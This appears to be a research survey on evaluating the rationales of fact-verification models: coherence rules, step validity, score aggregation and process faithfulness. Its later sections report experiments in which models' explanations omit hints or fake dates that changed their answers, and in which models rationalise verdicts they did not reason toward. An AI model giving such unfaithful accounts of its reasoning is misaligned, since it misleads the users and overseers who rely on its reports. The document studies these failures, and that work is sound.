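Verifiers and annotators often disagree about when evidence is strong enough to refute a claim. Pavlíček and colleagues examined the 15 cases in which Qwen answered "not enough information" despite having complete evidence for a definite verdict, and sorted them by the model's reasons. These categories are only a rough guide, because the language model Claude proposed them and no one validated them independently.

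In five cases Qwen did not draw a conclusion from a property that the annotators considered decisive. For example, the evidence described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, and the claim called it a horror film. The reference label is "refuted", but Qwen's rationale was that a science-fiction film can also be a horror film. Its verdict follows from this, so the rationale is coherent. The reference label is open to question here, because a film can belong to two genres much as a person can hold two citizenships, and FEVER's own guidance favours similar caution about the claim that Shakira is Canadian.

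In four other cases, the evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fabricated source, and the annotators took this as refutation. Qwen's reasoning was that the evidence didn't address the event itself. In another four, the model skipped a step, such as dividing two counts to check a percentage or judging whether a set of rules was "very strict". In the last two, its reasoning left unclear whether "started living" meant "was born".

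Pavlíček and colleagues suggest that the model was applying a stricter standard of proof than the annotators, and they treat the choice of standard as a matter of policy. Whether the reasoning supports the verdict depends on that standard, though coherence can't settle which standard to use. If a verifier is instructed to treat a satirical origin as refutation, but establishes such an origin and still concludes "not enough information", it has misapplied the labels.

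Instructions can also allow two verdicts for the same claim. One of Seo and colleagues' prompts calls for "not attributable" if any information in the claim is missing from the document, and for "contradictory" if any information contradicts it. Suppose a claim names the Tarn Bridge's designer and gives the wrong opening year, while the article names no designer and gives the year as 1913. Both conditions hold, and the prompt doesn't say which takes priority. Eliav and colleagues avoid the problem by giving contradictions priority over missing information. The ambiguity didn't harm Seo and colleagues' scores, because they merged the two labels before scoring.

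### Rules that enforce coherence

A program can check coherence if the verifier reports its findings in fixed fields. In Pavlíček and colleagues' system, the model returns a verdict, a stance and a confidence for each passage, an estimate of how much of the claim the evidence covers, and a written justification. The program then checks the verdict against four rules and replaces it with "not enough information" if it breaks any of them. The table gives the results for 293 claims in the condition that made evidence easy to find.

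| Rule | Requirement | Verdicts changed | Correct verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | "Supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage with the same stance and a confidence of 0.6 or more | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Coverage | "Supported" needs a report that the evidence covers the claim | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | Passages on opposite sides require "conflicting evidence", and that verdict requires such passages | 5 | 0 | 3 |
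| Attribution | If the claim seems to report a statement, a second model call must confirm that the evidence establishes who said what, and when | 10 | 7 | 1 |

The remaining nine changes replaced one wrong verdict with another, as in the Labor Day case.

The stance, coverage and conflict rules compare the model's verdict with its own findings, so they test a form of coherence. The attribution rule uses the evidence itself, so it is closer to a test of step validity. It also caused most of the losses of correct verdicts. Without it, the rules would have lost three correct verdicts and gained four.

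### What the rules cost

Correct verdicts fell from 220 to 215. The loss came entirely from AVeriTeC, the benchmark of real-world claims, where accuracy dropped from 71% to 65%. Always answering "refuted" would have scored 66% on the same 100 claims. On FEVER and FEVER 2.0, a follow-up with claims written to be difficult for verifiers, the combined number of correct verdicts rose by one with the rules.

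The rules did most of their harm by causing needless abstention. The system answered "not enough information" 33 times despite having complete evidence for a definite verdict, and the rules were responsible for 18 of those answers. Of the 18 verdicts they overturned, ten were correct and eight were already wrong, so removing the rules would have fixed only ten.

Some of the lost verdicts resulted from crude triggers. The attribution rule applied to any claim that contained a word from a list of reporting expressions. For example, the model refuted a claim that Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, had a declared case of coronavirus by March 11, 2020, citing a passage stating that the county had no confirmed cases on that date. The word "declared" triggered the attribution check, which rejected the refutation. The word "states" also triggered the check in a claim that 35% of revenue in Nigeria "goes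 to states", because it was parsed as a verb.

The stance rule can reject coherent reasoning that combines two passages, because it requires one passage to justify the verdict on its own. It overturned two correct "supported" verdicts because each relied on two passages that the model had marked as partial support. FEVER's claim about the Rodney King riots has the same structure, since it also needs two articles.

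The effect on accuracy also varies from model to model. Pavlíček and colleagues applied the stance, coverage and conflict rules, without the attribution rule, to the ten models that read identical evidence. The rules removed 57 correct verdicts and corrected 22 wrong ones. Their net effect ranged from a gain of four correct verdicts for one model to a loss of fifteen for another. The model with the largest loss often reported low coverage for claims it called "supported", and the coverage rule alone overturned 15 of its verdicts. A low coverage figure does contradict a "supported" verdict, but the figure may be wrong rather than the verdict.

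These results come from one set of rules and fairly small samples, and the researchers had used the 293 claims while developing the system. But the comparison is direct because it scores the same replies before and after the rules are applied. When the system had to search full document collections, the rules did more harm, removing 20 correct verdicts and correcting six wrong ones.

Pavlíček and colleagues would keep such rules, because readers have little use for verdicts they can't trace to a passage, however often those verdicts are right. They recommend reporting accuracy both before and after the rules apply, so that the rules' errors are visible. They also point out that a rule that can only abstain discards useful information. In the Labor Day case and the four like it, a program that derived the verdict from the passage assessments would have returned the correct label. Across the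 ten models, this repair would have worked in 19 of the 27 contradictory cases. It is promising, but it would sometimes replace one wrong verdict with another.

A program can also give the model a chance to correct itself. In Sanayei and colleagues' system for grading the work of AI assistants, one model proposes findings, and a separate check compares each with its source and returns any rejected finding with a reason, so that the model can revise it. The system accepts a verdict only if the verified findings support it. In one example, an assistant's report had to match the account data it had retrieved. The report gave the total spent at Amazon as $1,147, but the account data gave $1,832.48, so the two verified figures supported the verdict that the assistant had not met the requirement. If the system runs out of budget before it can accept a verdict, it records the requirement as unmet.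 That default is riskier than "not enough information", because a reader can't distinguish it from a real finding of failure without checking the evidence recorded with the verdict.

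## Faithfulness as step validity: whether each step is sound

A rationale can cover every part of a claim and lead logically to its verdict, yet still depend on a false finding. Seo and colleagues' third criterion, faithfulness, covers such cases by requiring each inference step to be "logically sound and justified". "Step validity" is a clearer name, since "faithfulness" has other meanings. Seo and colleagues also use a different name, "reasoning quality", in their instructions to the judge. The judge must give 0 to a rationale that misreads a fact, distorts a meaning, draws an unsupported inference or asserts a cause that the document doesn't mention. A judge has to read the evidence to assess step validity, but not to assess coherence.

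### Reports and inferences

Most steps either report what the evidence contains or infer something from it. For example, "The article gives 1931 as the opening year" is a report, while "The bridge is therefore older than the town hall, which opened in 1950" is an inference. In one prompt, Seo and colleagues told verifiers to mark each step as an extraction, an inference or a conclusion, which helps a judge know what to check.

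A step that reports evidence fails if the evidence doesn't contain what the step attributes to it, and a step that draws an inference fails if its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. Either can fail even if what it states is true. Lee and Hockenmaier call the first requirement groundedness and the second validity, and illustrate them with the false statement that Albert Einstein died in 1965. The statement is ungrounded if the source gives the year as 1955. It is invalid if earlier steps established that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, since those figures give 1955.

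### A miscount in a malaria trial

One of the errors that Seo and colleagues collected shows how a single bad step can spoil a careful rationale. The evidence describes a trial in which volunteers received a vaccine or a placebo before exposure to malaria. A table lists 20 patients, numbered from 0 to 19. Patients 0 to 13 received the vaccine, and patients 14 to 19 received the placebo. The claim that the two groups' infection rates differ by 0.643 is correct.

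| | Correct value | GPT-4o's value |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated patients | 14 | 13 |
| Vaccinated and infected | 5 | 5 |
| Vaccinated and not infected | 9 | 8 |
| Infection rate with vaccine | 5/14 = 0.357 | 5/13 = 0.385 |
| Infection rate with placebo | 6/6 = 1 | 6/6 = 1 |
| Difference | 0.643 | 0.615 |
| Verdict | Attributable | Not attributable |

GPT-4o gave the right range for the vaccine group but counted 13 patients in it, although the range 0 to 13 contains 14. It counted the placebo group correctly. The rationale is coherent, because the divisions and subtraction are right given its numbers, and 0.615 is different from 0.643. It is also complete, because it checks the only quantity in the claim. It fails only on step validity, yet the judge, GPT-4o-mini, passed it on all three criteria. If the claim had given the difference as 0.7, the same miscount would have led to a correct verdict.

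*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) analyses the mistakes of a small verifier with one billion parameters and lists errors in reasoning steps separately. Its arithmetic category covers cases where the verifier gets the structure of a problem right but computes the wrong answer. Another category, "hallucinated justification", covers confident reasoning that the document doesn't support.

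### The hunter and the unanimous vote

Misreadings can be harder to spot than wrong numbers. In another of Seo and colleagues' cases, a news story describes a photographer who left his car in a safari park and crept up on a lion, which the story calls "the hunter". The claim repeats much of the story but ends by saying that the camera's clicking alerted the lion "to the hunter's presence", when in the story it alerted the lion to the photographer.

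OpenAI's o3-mini first identified "the hunter" as the story's name for the lion. At the end of the claim, it interpreted the same phrase as clearly referring to the photographer, and it approved the claim. Although the claim's writer may well have meant the photographer, the claim uses "the hunter" for the lion one sentence earlier, so o3-mini needed to explain why the meaning had changed, and it did not.

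In assessing the city council's "unanimous" vote, o3-mini reported the transcript accurately but concluded too much from it, so the error was in the inference rather than the reading. A judge needs to know how strict the instructions were before calling an inference unsound. Here the prompt required only that a claim be "strongly implied" by the document, but two annotators rejected the reasoning even under that looser standard.

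Misinterpreted evidence accounted for 36.8% of the 68 verifier errors that Seo and colleagues confirmed. Over-generalisations, such as the unanimous vote, made up 8.8%, and numerical errors 7.3%. Together, these failures of step validity made up 52.9% of the errors, slightly more than missed details, at 47.1%. The shares may not hold for verifier errors in general, because the collection contains only rationales that GPT-4o-mini had passed on all three criteria and so leaves out the errors it caught.

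### Scoring the findings on each sub-claim

Eliav and colleagues score the search for evidence separately from the finding that the verifier draws from it. For a claim with n sub-claims, the formulas are:

Attribution = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

Entailment = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

Here aᵢ is 1 if the verifier identifies evidence that can justify the label for sub-claim i, or correctly finds that no such evidence exists, and eᵢ is 1 if the verifier's finding on that sub-claim matches a human evaluator's. Both are otherwise 0. Suppose a verifier quotes the right sentences about the Tarn Bridge's opening year and designer, but takes the sentence about Karl Moe as support for the sub-claim about Ada Lind. Its attribution score is 2/2 and its entailment score is 1/2.

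Eliav and colleagues applied the formulas to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview. They drew 20 claims from each of two datasets. ClaimVerify contains sentences written by AI search engines and the sources they cited, and TofuEval contains summaries of interviews. Each model checked every claim twice, once with plain instructions only to decide whether the document supported the claim, and once with the CLATTER instructions to split the claim, find evidence for each part, label each part and combine the labels. Two of the researchers scored the resulting 160 reasoning traces by hand, along with 40 outputs from DecompScore, an existing prompt that only splits claims.

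| Instructions | Model | Sub-claims per claim | Soundness of the split | Completeness | Attribution | Entailment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.55 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Plain | QwQ-32B | 1.67 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| CLATTER | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| CLATTER | QwQ-32B | 2.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
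| DecompScore | QwQ-32B | 4.47 | 0.98 | 0.95 | – | – | – |

All 160 traces have an aggregation score of 1.00, so a judge who tested only coherence would have found nothing wrong with them, even though some of their findings were false.

Attribution improved most, but the gain partly reflects better documentation of findings. Missing evidence lowers the score as much as wrong evidence, and the plain instructions didn't require citations, so a model could lose points for a correct finding that it didn't document. Entailment is a better guide to whether the findings were right, and it rose by 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.09 for QwQ.

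Higher attribution scores didn't always come with higher entailment scores. On ClaimVerify, the CLATTER instructions raised DeepSeek-R1's attribution from 0.72 to 0.95, but its entailment fell from 0.95 to 0.87. On TofuEval, its entailment rose from 0.75 to 0.93. With 20 claims in each group, the fall of 0.08 equals fewer than two wholly wrong claims, so it may be due to chance.

Eliav and colleagues also measured verdict accuracy on 500 claims from each of three datasets. The CLATTER instructions raised the accuracy of four reasoning models by an average of 3.76 percentage points. In a smaller test with eight models, telling the models to split claims, without the other instructions, lowered average accuracy from 74.1% to 73.3%. Accuracy reached 76.4% when the instructions also called for three labels and for evidence on each part, so most of the benefit seems to come from comparing each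 part with the source.

The two formulas score the finding on a sub-claim, not the steps that led to it, so they are limited as tests of step validity. The malaria claim has one sub-claim, so GPT-4o's entailment score would be 0, and it would still be 0 if every number in GPT-4o's calculation had been wrong.

### Labelling the steps themselves

An older benchmark, REVEAL, has labels for individual steps. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) collected 1,002 answers that three language models, now long out of date, gave to questions. The answers contain 3,360 reasoning steps. The same labels also suit rationales for verdicts on claims, which REVEAL does not include.

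Annotators first decided whether each step was relevant to the question. They then classed it as an attribution step (one that introduces a fact that needs a source), a logical step (one that draws on earlier steps), or both. They compared each attribution step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and labelled it fully attributable, partially attributable, contradictory or unsupported. They labelled each logical step correct or incorrect.

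Annotators judging the logic had to assume that the stated facts were true. One example answer says Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the comparison counts as a correct logical step because it follows from the two figures. The error counts against the step that introduced it.

When the error is itself logical, however, Jacovi and colleagues leave the correctness of any later logical step undefined. In the malaria rationale, the divisions would count as correct if the figure of 13 patients were a misreported fact, but would have no label if it were a faulty inference from the range. A judge needs to decide in advance how to label such steps, or two people may count different numbers of errors in the same rationale.

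Unsupported facts were far more common than bad logic. In 77.3% of the answers, at least one step was not fully attributable, while 18.5% contained a logical error. But an unsupported step can still be true, as were 21 of the 40 that the researchers checked. The software had often retrieved paragraphs that were irrelevant or insufficient on their own.

Newer systems seem to have a similar weakness. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (2026) examines the reasoning of search agents that reached correct answers and attributes most of the errors in individual steps to "document hallucinations". These errors became more frequent as the agents took more steps.

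A model that checks facts well may still check logic poorly. Lee and Hockenmaier compared several models' scores on these two tasks in REVEAL and found only a weak correlation. One model, trained to detect whether one text entails another, had the highest macro F1 for judging whether evidence supported a step (88.4%) but the lowest for judging logical correctness (47.3%). It therefore makes sense to test a judge on reports and inferences separately.

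### Ten types of error in multi-hop reasoning

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) uses a more detailed list of errors for multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several passages. It works differently from an older fact-checking system of the same name. Each reasoning step must state one relation between two things, for example that Karl Moe designed the Tarn Bridge, and the passages must support it. While one model writes the steps, a second checks each one and sends back any faulty step with an error type, a diagnosis and advice on how to fix it.

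The table gives the ten types and the criterion that each comes closest to.

| Error type | What the step does | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Overthinking | Continues after reaching the answer | None |
| Inefficiency | Adds text that neither reports nor infers anything | None |
| Off-topic | Collects facts that don't lead to the answer | None |
| Redundancy | Repeats an earlier step | None |
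| Unsupported | Uses something absent from the evidence | Step validity |
| Contradictory | Conflicts with the evidence | Step validity |
| Premature attribution | Connects two things but skips the link between them | Step validity |
| Information miss | Overlooks a necessary fact in the evidence | Completeness or step validity |
| Logical fallacy | Infers a relation that the earlier steps don't prove | Step validity |
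| Wrong conclusion | Gives an answer that the steps don't lead to | Logical coherence |

The first four are procedural errors, and the checking model looks for them first. They waste effort, but a repeated or irrelevant statement can still be true, so a judge who applies Seo and colleagues' definition should not fail a rationale for these errors.

Of the other errors, premature attribution is the easiest to miss. In one example, a model gives the date of a film director's death before establishing who directed the film. The date may be accurate, but the model has not yet connected it to the question. The model then gives the director's name when the answer should have been a film title.

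With the checks, average accuracy for five models over three benchmarks rose from 76.7% to 85.6%. When the models checked their own steps instead, accuracy fell to 75.2%. Kwon and colleagues also trained versions of the checking model without examples of one category of error. Leaving out attribution errors lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 2.6 points, depending on which model wrote the steps, while leaving out logical errors lowered it by 0.7 to 1.3. These results cover only final answers, so they don't show how many invalid steps remained. The test questions were also favourable, because the researchers had removed those for which their software found no fully supported path to the answer.

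### Combining the scores of several steps

Once a judge has scored every step, a rule must turn the scores into one result for the rationale. Suppose a claim says that the Tarn Bridge was more than 80 years old when it closed. A verifier writes the following rationale, and a judge estimates the probability that each step is correct, given the steps before it:

1. The article gives 1931 as the opening year (0.98).
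2. The article gives 2010 as the closing year (0.98).
3. The bridge was open for 89 years (0.10).
4. 89 is more than 80 (0.95).
5. The claim is supported (0.95).

The bridge was open for 79 years, so the third step and the verdict are both wrong. The table shows the result under four rules. The last column adds five accurate but useless reports, each with a score of 0.98, before the final step.

| Rule | Original rationale | With five useless steps added |
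|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Averaging the step scores gives a fairly high score to a calculation ruined by an error, and padding raises it further. Taking the minimum gives the rationale the score of its worst step, which has nearly the same effect as failing it for one error. Multiplying the scores also lowers the result for an error, but the product falls as the rationale gets longer. Twenty steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.36.

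These rules are familiar from process reward models, which score each step of a solution. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines the minimum, the average and the last-step score as ways to combine the step scores. The last-step score, which seems absurd in the example, is reasonable for some models. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) explains that these models estimate the chance of reaching the right final answer from the current point. The last estimate therefore already takes the whole solution into account. When each score is the probability that the step itself is correct, as here, the minimum or the product is appropriate.

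Experiments don't clearly favour one rule. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compared four rules for choosing among solutions to mathematical problems, and the average did slightly better than the minimum. The researchers still adopted the minimum, because a single error invalidates a proof.

Seo and colleagues' judge also fails a rationale for a single error if it is "fundamental". Jacovi and colleagues require every relevant step to be correct. They found that language models judged answers much better when the models assessed each step and a program applied this rule than when the models judged the whole answer at once. Macro F1 rose from 35.6% to 71.9% for GPT-3 and from 61.9% to 76.4% for PaLM 2. The comparison somewhat favours the strict rule because the reference labels follow it too.

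There is also a practical reason to be strict. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that people use reasoning traces for debugging and teaching, where one wrong step can do harm even if the final answer is right. Similarly, an editor who takes a date from a verifier's rationale can pick up an error even if the verdict is right.

But failing every rationale that contains an error treats harmless and decisive mistakes alike. A second rationale about the Tarn Bridge might calculate 79 years correctly and reject the claim, but add that the article describes Moe as Norwegian, which it doesn't. If the scores are 0.98, 0.98, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.95, all four rules give this rationale the same result as the first, even though its only error doesn't affect the verdict.

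Such errors are common in the long traces of reasoning models. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), 79.6% of erroneous steps have no connection to the final answer. The share is probably lower in a short rationale written for a reader, since long traces often include attempts that the model later abandons. Lee and Hockenmaier note that existing metrics give low scores to a wrong step even when the model later corrects it.

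A judge can separate the two Tarn Bridge rationales by removing the invalid steps and checking whether the verdict still follows. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a system like this, in which a verifier labels each step as entailed, contradicted, not in context or unverifiable, and a program derives the answer from the verified steps alone. The first rationale has no basis for its verdict without its third step, while the second still supports its verdict without the remark about Moe. It is therefore useful to report both whether every step is valid and whether the verdict survives without the invalid ones.

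### Steps that need background knowledge

Some steps are true and necessary but have no basis in the evidence. In one of Seo and colleagues' cases, o3-mini checked the claim that the Araona language has 19 consonants, including "the Spanish ñ". The document's consonant table contains the phonetic symbol ɲ, and o3-mini approved the claim by relying on the fact that this symbol stands for the sound of ñ. The fact is correct, but Seo and colleagues say it came from outside the document.

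They classed the case as ambiguous rather than an error. Of the 159 ambiguous cases they found, 20.1% depended on knowledge that a model or annotator might lack. They mention in their guidance for annotators that Christmas is in December and that H₂O is water. Few people would want a document to state these facts, but the line between common and specialised knowledge depends on the reader.

Whether a step is sound can also depend on the verifier's instructions. Under the prompt that o3-mini received, the document only had to strongly imply the claim, and a reader who knows the phonetic symbol would say it does. Another of Seo and colleagues' prompts told verifiers to use only information in the document, and the same step would break that rule.

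Jacovi and colleagues encountered this problem in REVEAL. Of the 21 true steps that lacked support, 13 had relevant paragraphs but needed further reasoning or knowledge, such as which football teams play in Spain's La Liga. Background knowledge was also the most common difficulty in attribution steps that annotators disagreed on, affecting about a quarter of them.

It isn't easy to detect these steps automatically. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* proposes blanking out the passages that a step cites and measuring how much the verifier's opinion changes. Let c be the confidence that the model states for a step, p₀ the verifier's probability that the step is entailed when the cited passages are blank, and p₁ the probability with the full text. The method compares two quantities:

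Required information = KL(c ‖ p₀)

Observed information = KL(p₁ ‖ p₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability is from another: KL(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)). The method flags a step if the observed information is less than the required information. With c = 0.95, p₀ = 0.50 and p₁ = 0.70, the step requires 0.71 bits and the passages provide 0.12, so the stated confidence is too high.

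This test can miss a step's reliance on background knowledge if the verifier has the same knowledge. A verifier that already knows what ɲ means may give the step a probability of 0.95 even with the passages blank. A stated confidence of 0.95 then requires no information from the passages, so the step passes even though the document contributes nothing to it.

Another approach is to look for the missing fact. Kwon and colleagues describe a question about the film for which Lauren Bacall's husband won his only Oscar. The passages name Humphrey Bogart's winning film and mention a radio series in which he starred with Bacall, but not that the two were married. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed one necessary passage from each question and trained the checking model to recognise the gap and write a search query. Retrieving passages with these queries raised average accuracy from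 44.9% to 85.8%. The test used only 100 questions per benchmark for each of three models, but the gain was large for every model.

When a search isn't possible, the verifier can still state the outside fact as a separate step and label it as background knowledge. A judge can then look up the claim "The symbol ɲ represents the Spanish ñ" and decide whether the instructions permit it. "The document says that ɲ represents the Spanish ñ" would misreport the document under any instructions.

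## Other meanings of faithfulness

Besides step validity, "faithfulness" has two common meanings. It can mean that a text agrees with its source, so that everything in a rationale comes from the evidence. It can also mean process faithfulness, where the rationale accurately reports what caused the model's verdict. A judge can check agreement with a source by comparing the rationale with the evidence, but process faithfulness depends on what happened inside the model.

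Lee and Hockenmaier found that researchers who study written reasoning most often define faithfulness as logical consistency with the question or with earlier steps. This definition combines accurate reporting with sound inference. *Explainable Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Bordea, 2025), a thesis that compares explanations by four small open-weight models, uses a narrower definition, in which a faithful explanation contains only information found in the evidence. In one run on claims about numbers, Bordea gave the models the label and asked only for an explanation. Google's Gemma scored highest for faithfulness, which Bordea attributes to its long answers that included much of the evidence. A model can therefore score well on this measure by copying the evidence.

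### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates process faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Its example is a court that uses a model to predict whether someone will reoffend. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how the model reached its prediction, since the court may then rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

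They argue that people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. They also advise against using reference labels in tests of faithfulness, since people need to interpret a model's wrong predictions as well as its correct ones.

The same limit applies to the language model that Seo and colleagues used as a judge. It was given the document, the claim and the verifier's response, none of which shows what caused the verdict. A plausible rationale can also contain an invalid step. GPT-4o miscounted the patients in the malaria trial, but the judge still accepted its rationale.

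### Three rationales for one verdict

An invented example shows how the three meanings differ. The claim is that Karl Moe designed the Tarn Bridge, which opened between the two world wars. The article names Moe as the designer and gives 1931 as the opening year, so "supported" is correct. But the verifier has a hidden fault. It approves any claim displayed with a "verified" badge, and this claim has one. The table shows three rationales the verifier might write.

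| Rationale | Valid steps? | Agrees with the source? | Reports the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The article names Moe and gives 1931. The First World War ended in 1918 and the Second began in 1939, so the bridge opened between them. | Yes | No | No |
| The bridge opened in 1931, so its designer was Karl Moe. | No | Yes | No |
| The claim has a "verified" badge, and claims with badges are always true. | No | No | Yes |

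The argument from the war dates is sound if the verifier's instructions allow common knowledge, but it doesn't meet Bordea's definition because the article doesn't mention the wars. The rationale that infers the designer from the year uses only facts from the article, but the year gives no reason to believe the claim about the designer. The rationale about the badge is a bad argument, but it is the only one that would alert a developer to the fault.

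A rationale can be faithful to a bad reasoning process. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for process faithfulness, instructs its judge to keep faithfulness separate from the correctness of the steps. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also says that faithfulness doesn't strictly require sound reasoning, because a model can itself reason incorrectly. It does require "completeness", meaning that the rationale discloses every critical cause of the answer, not that it checks every part of a claim.

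### Planting a hint

Reading a rationale isn't enough to judge its process faithfulness, so researchers test this by experiment. They often add something to the input that changes the model's answer, then check whether the rationale mentions the addition.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now long out of date. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in multiple-choice questions so that the right answer always had the same letter. The models then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations justified the chosen option and never mentioned the pattern.

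Newer models acknowledge hints more often, but not reliably. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that had influenced its answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with six types of hint, using 498 multiple-choice questions and 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

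A keyword search of Young's data found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. The lower figure matters more for a verifier that shows readers only a final explanation. All these rates are approximate, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Models behave similarly when they judge other texts instead of answering exam questions. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two texts and give a reason. They attached invented dates, 1950 to one text and 2025 to the other, then swapped the dates. Each test used 100 pairs. On answers to factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first text 30 percentage points more often when it was dated 2025 than when it was dated 1950. On creative writing, the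 difference for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points. Neither model ever mentioned the dates in these tests.

A model can mention an influence in its reasons and still be affected by it. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its reasons on the factual questions, but the dates still shifted its choices by 32 points. A fact verifier may have good grounds to prefer a newer source, but its rationale should then mention the date.

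Researchers can also change details already in the input. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) did this with medical questions and found cases where models gave misleading accounts of which evidence had influenced their answers.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an omitted hint may show only that the rationale is incomplete, because a short text can't list everything that influenced a model. They first reproduced the usual result, with at least 80% of rationales failing to mention a hint that had changed the answer. When they replaced these rationales with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings and 60% of the time in one, so some of them had contributed to the answer despite omitting the hint.

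They also gave the models more attempts. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the small model Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. For hints in metadata or visual marks, extra attempts made little difference.

The objection shows that an omission doesn't mean the whole rationale is made up. That is less reassuring for someone using a verifier, who usually receives only one rationale. If it leaves out the factor that decided the verdict, the user won't learn about that factor, whatever the reason for the omission.

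### Removing the cited evidence

Tests on fact verification can target the evidence instead. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, asked verifiers for a verdict and the sentences that justified it. They then removed those sentences and asked again. A verifier that depends on the cited evidence should switch to "not enough information". Their main measure of the immediate response is:

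Immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁/a₀

Here a₀ is the accuracy with all the evidence, and a₁ is the accuracy after the first removal, measured against the same reference labels. The table gives results on FEVER claims that the evidence supports or refutes.

| Verifier | Initial accuracy | Immediate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.24% | 54.91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.78% | 75.15% |
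| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 83.08% | 43.79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard training on claims with evidence | 96.18% | 10.75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with and without the evidence | 95.66% | 99.06% |

With standard training, Llama's accuracy fell only from 96% to about 86% without the sentences it had cited. This version had the best initial accuracy in the table and depended least on its stated evidence. This may be partly because Deng and colleagues left out claims labelled "not enough information", so this version was not trained to give that answer. The last version was trained to give it whenever the evidence was missing. That training reduced accuracy on some claims outside FEVER. On a set about climate change, the model's initial accuracy was 74.86%, compared with 84.45% after standard training.

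A verifier can also have a good reason to keep its verdict after the removal. FEVER's annotators marked enough evidence to settle each claim, but not every sentence that would, so another relevant sentence may remain. Even a perfect score would show only that the verdict depends on the cited sentences. It wouldn't establish process faithfulness, because the model could still have used those sentences differently from the way its rationale describes.

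### Changing the rationale

Researchers can test the written argument itself by editing it and checking whether the verdict changes to match. Devasier (2026) did this in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* with real-world claims from AVeriTeC, using two labels and giving the model the evidence. The model, LLaDA-8B, is a diffusion model, which can fill in the words of its answer in any order. Its verdict was usually fixed within the first few steps, before the justification was finished, even when the instructions put the justification first.

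Devasier then fixed a wrong verdict in place and let the model, LLaDA, write a justification around it. According to another language model used as judge, LLaDA rationalised the wrong verdict in 56% of cases. It used faulty logic in 37% and invented facts in 13%, with other failures making up the rest. In the remaining 44%, the justification contradicted the fixed verdict and supported the right one.

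For the reverse test, Devasier kept these justifications fixed, hid words such as "true" and "unsupported", and had the model fill in the verdict. Accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% for justifications written by AVeriTeC's annotators. So LLaDA can invent reasons for a verdict it already has, but it also uses an existing justification to choose its verdict.

When Devasier blocked the verdict until 90% of the justification was in place, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%. The model often reached the right verdict early, then changed it as errors accumulated in the justification.

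These results come from one model and very short justifications. Most language models write from left to right, so a rationale can only have caused the verdict if it comes before it, and even then it may not have.

### ClearCheck's equal scores

Seo and colleagues trained ClearCheck, a verifier that can write its reasoning before the verdict or give the verdict alone. They tested each format on 1,590 claims, after correcting wrong labels and removing ambiguous cases. ClearCheck scored 83.8 macro F1 in both formats.

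This suggests that ClearCheck can reach verdicts of the same overall quality without writing out its reasoning. Devasier found something similar with Llama 3.1 8B, which had an accuracy of 72.5% when it gave the justification first and 69.7% when it gave the verdict first.

However, written reasoning and direct answers can get equal scores while giving different verdicts, and ClearCheck's scores on individual benchmarks do differ a little. On CoverBench, which includes claims about tables and other complex formats, it scored 67.9 with written reasoning and 69.0 with direct answers. On Hover, whose claims require several pieces of evidence, it scored 84.3 with written reasoning and 83.9 with direct answers.

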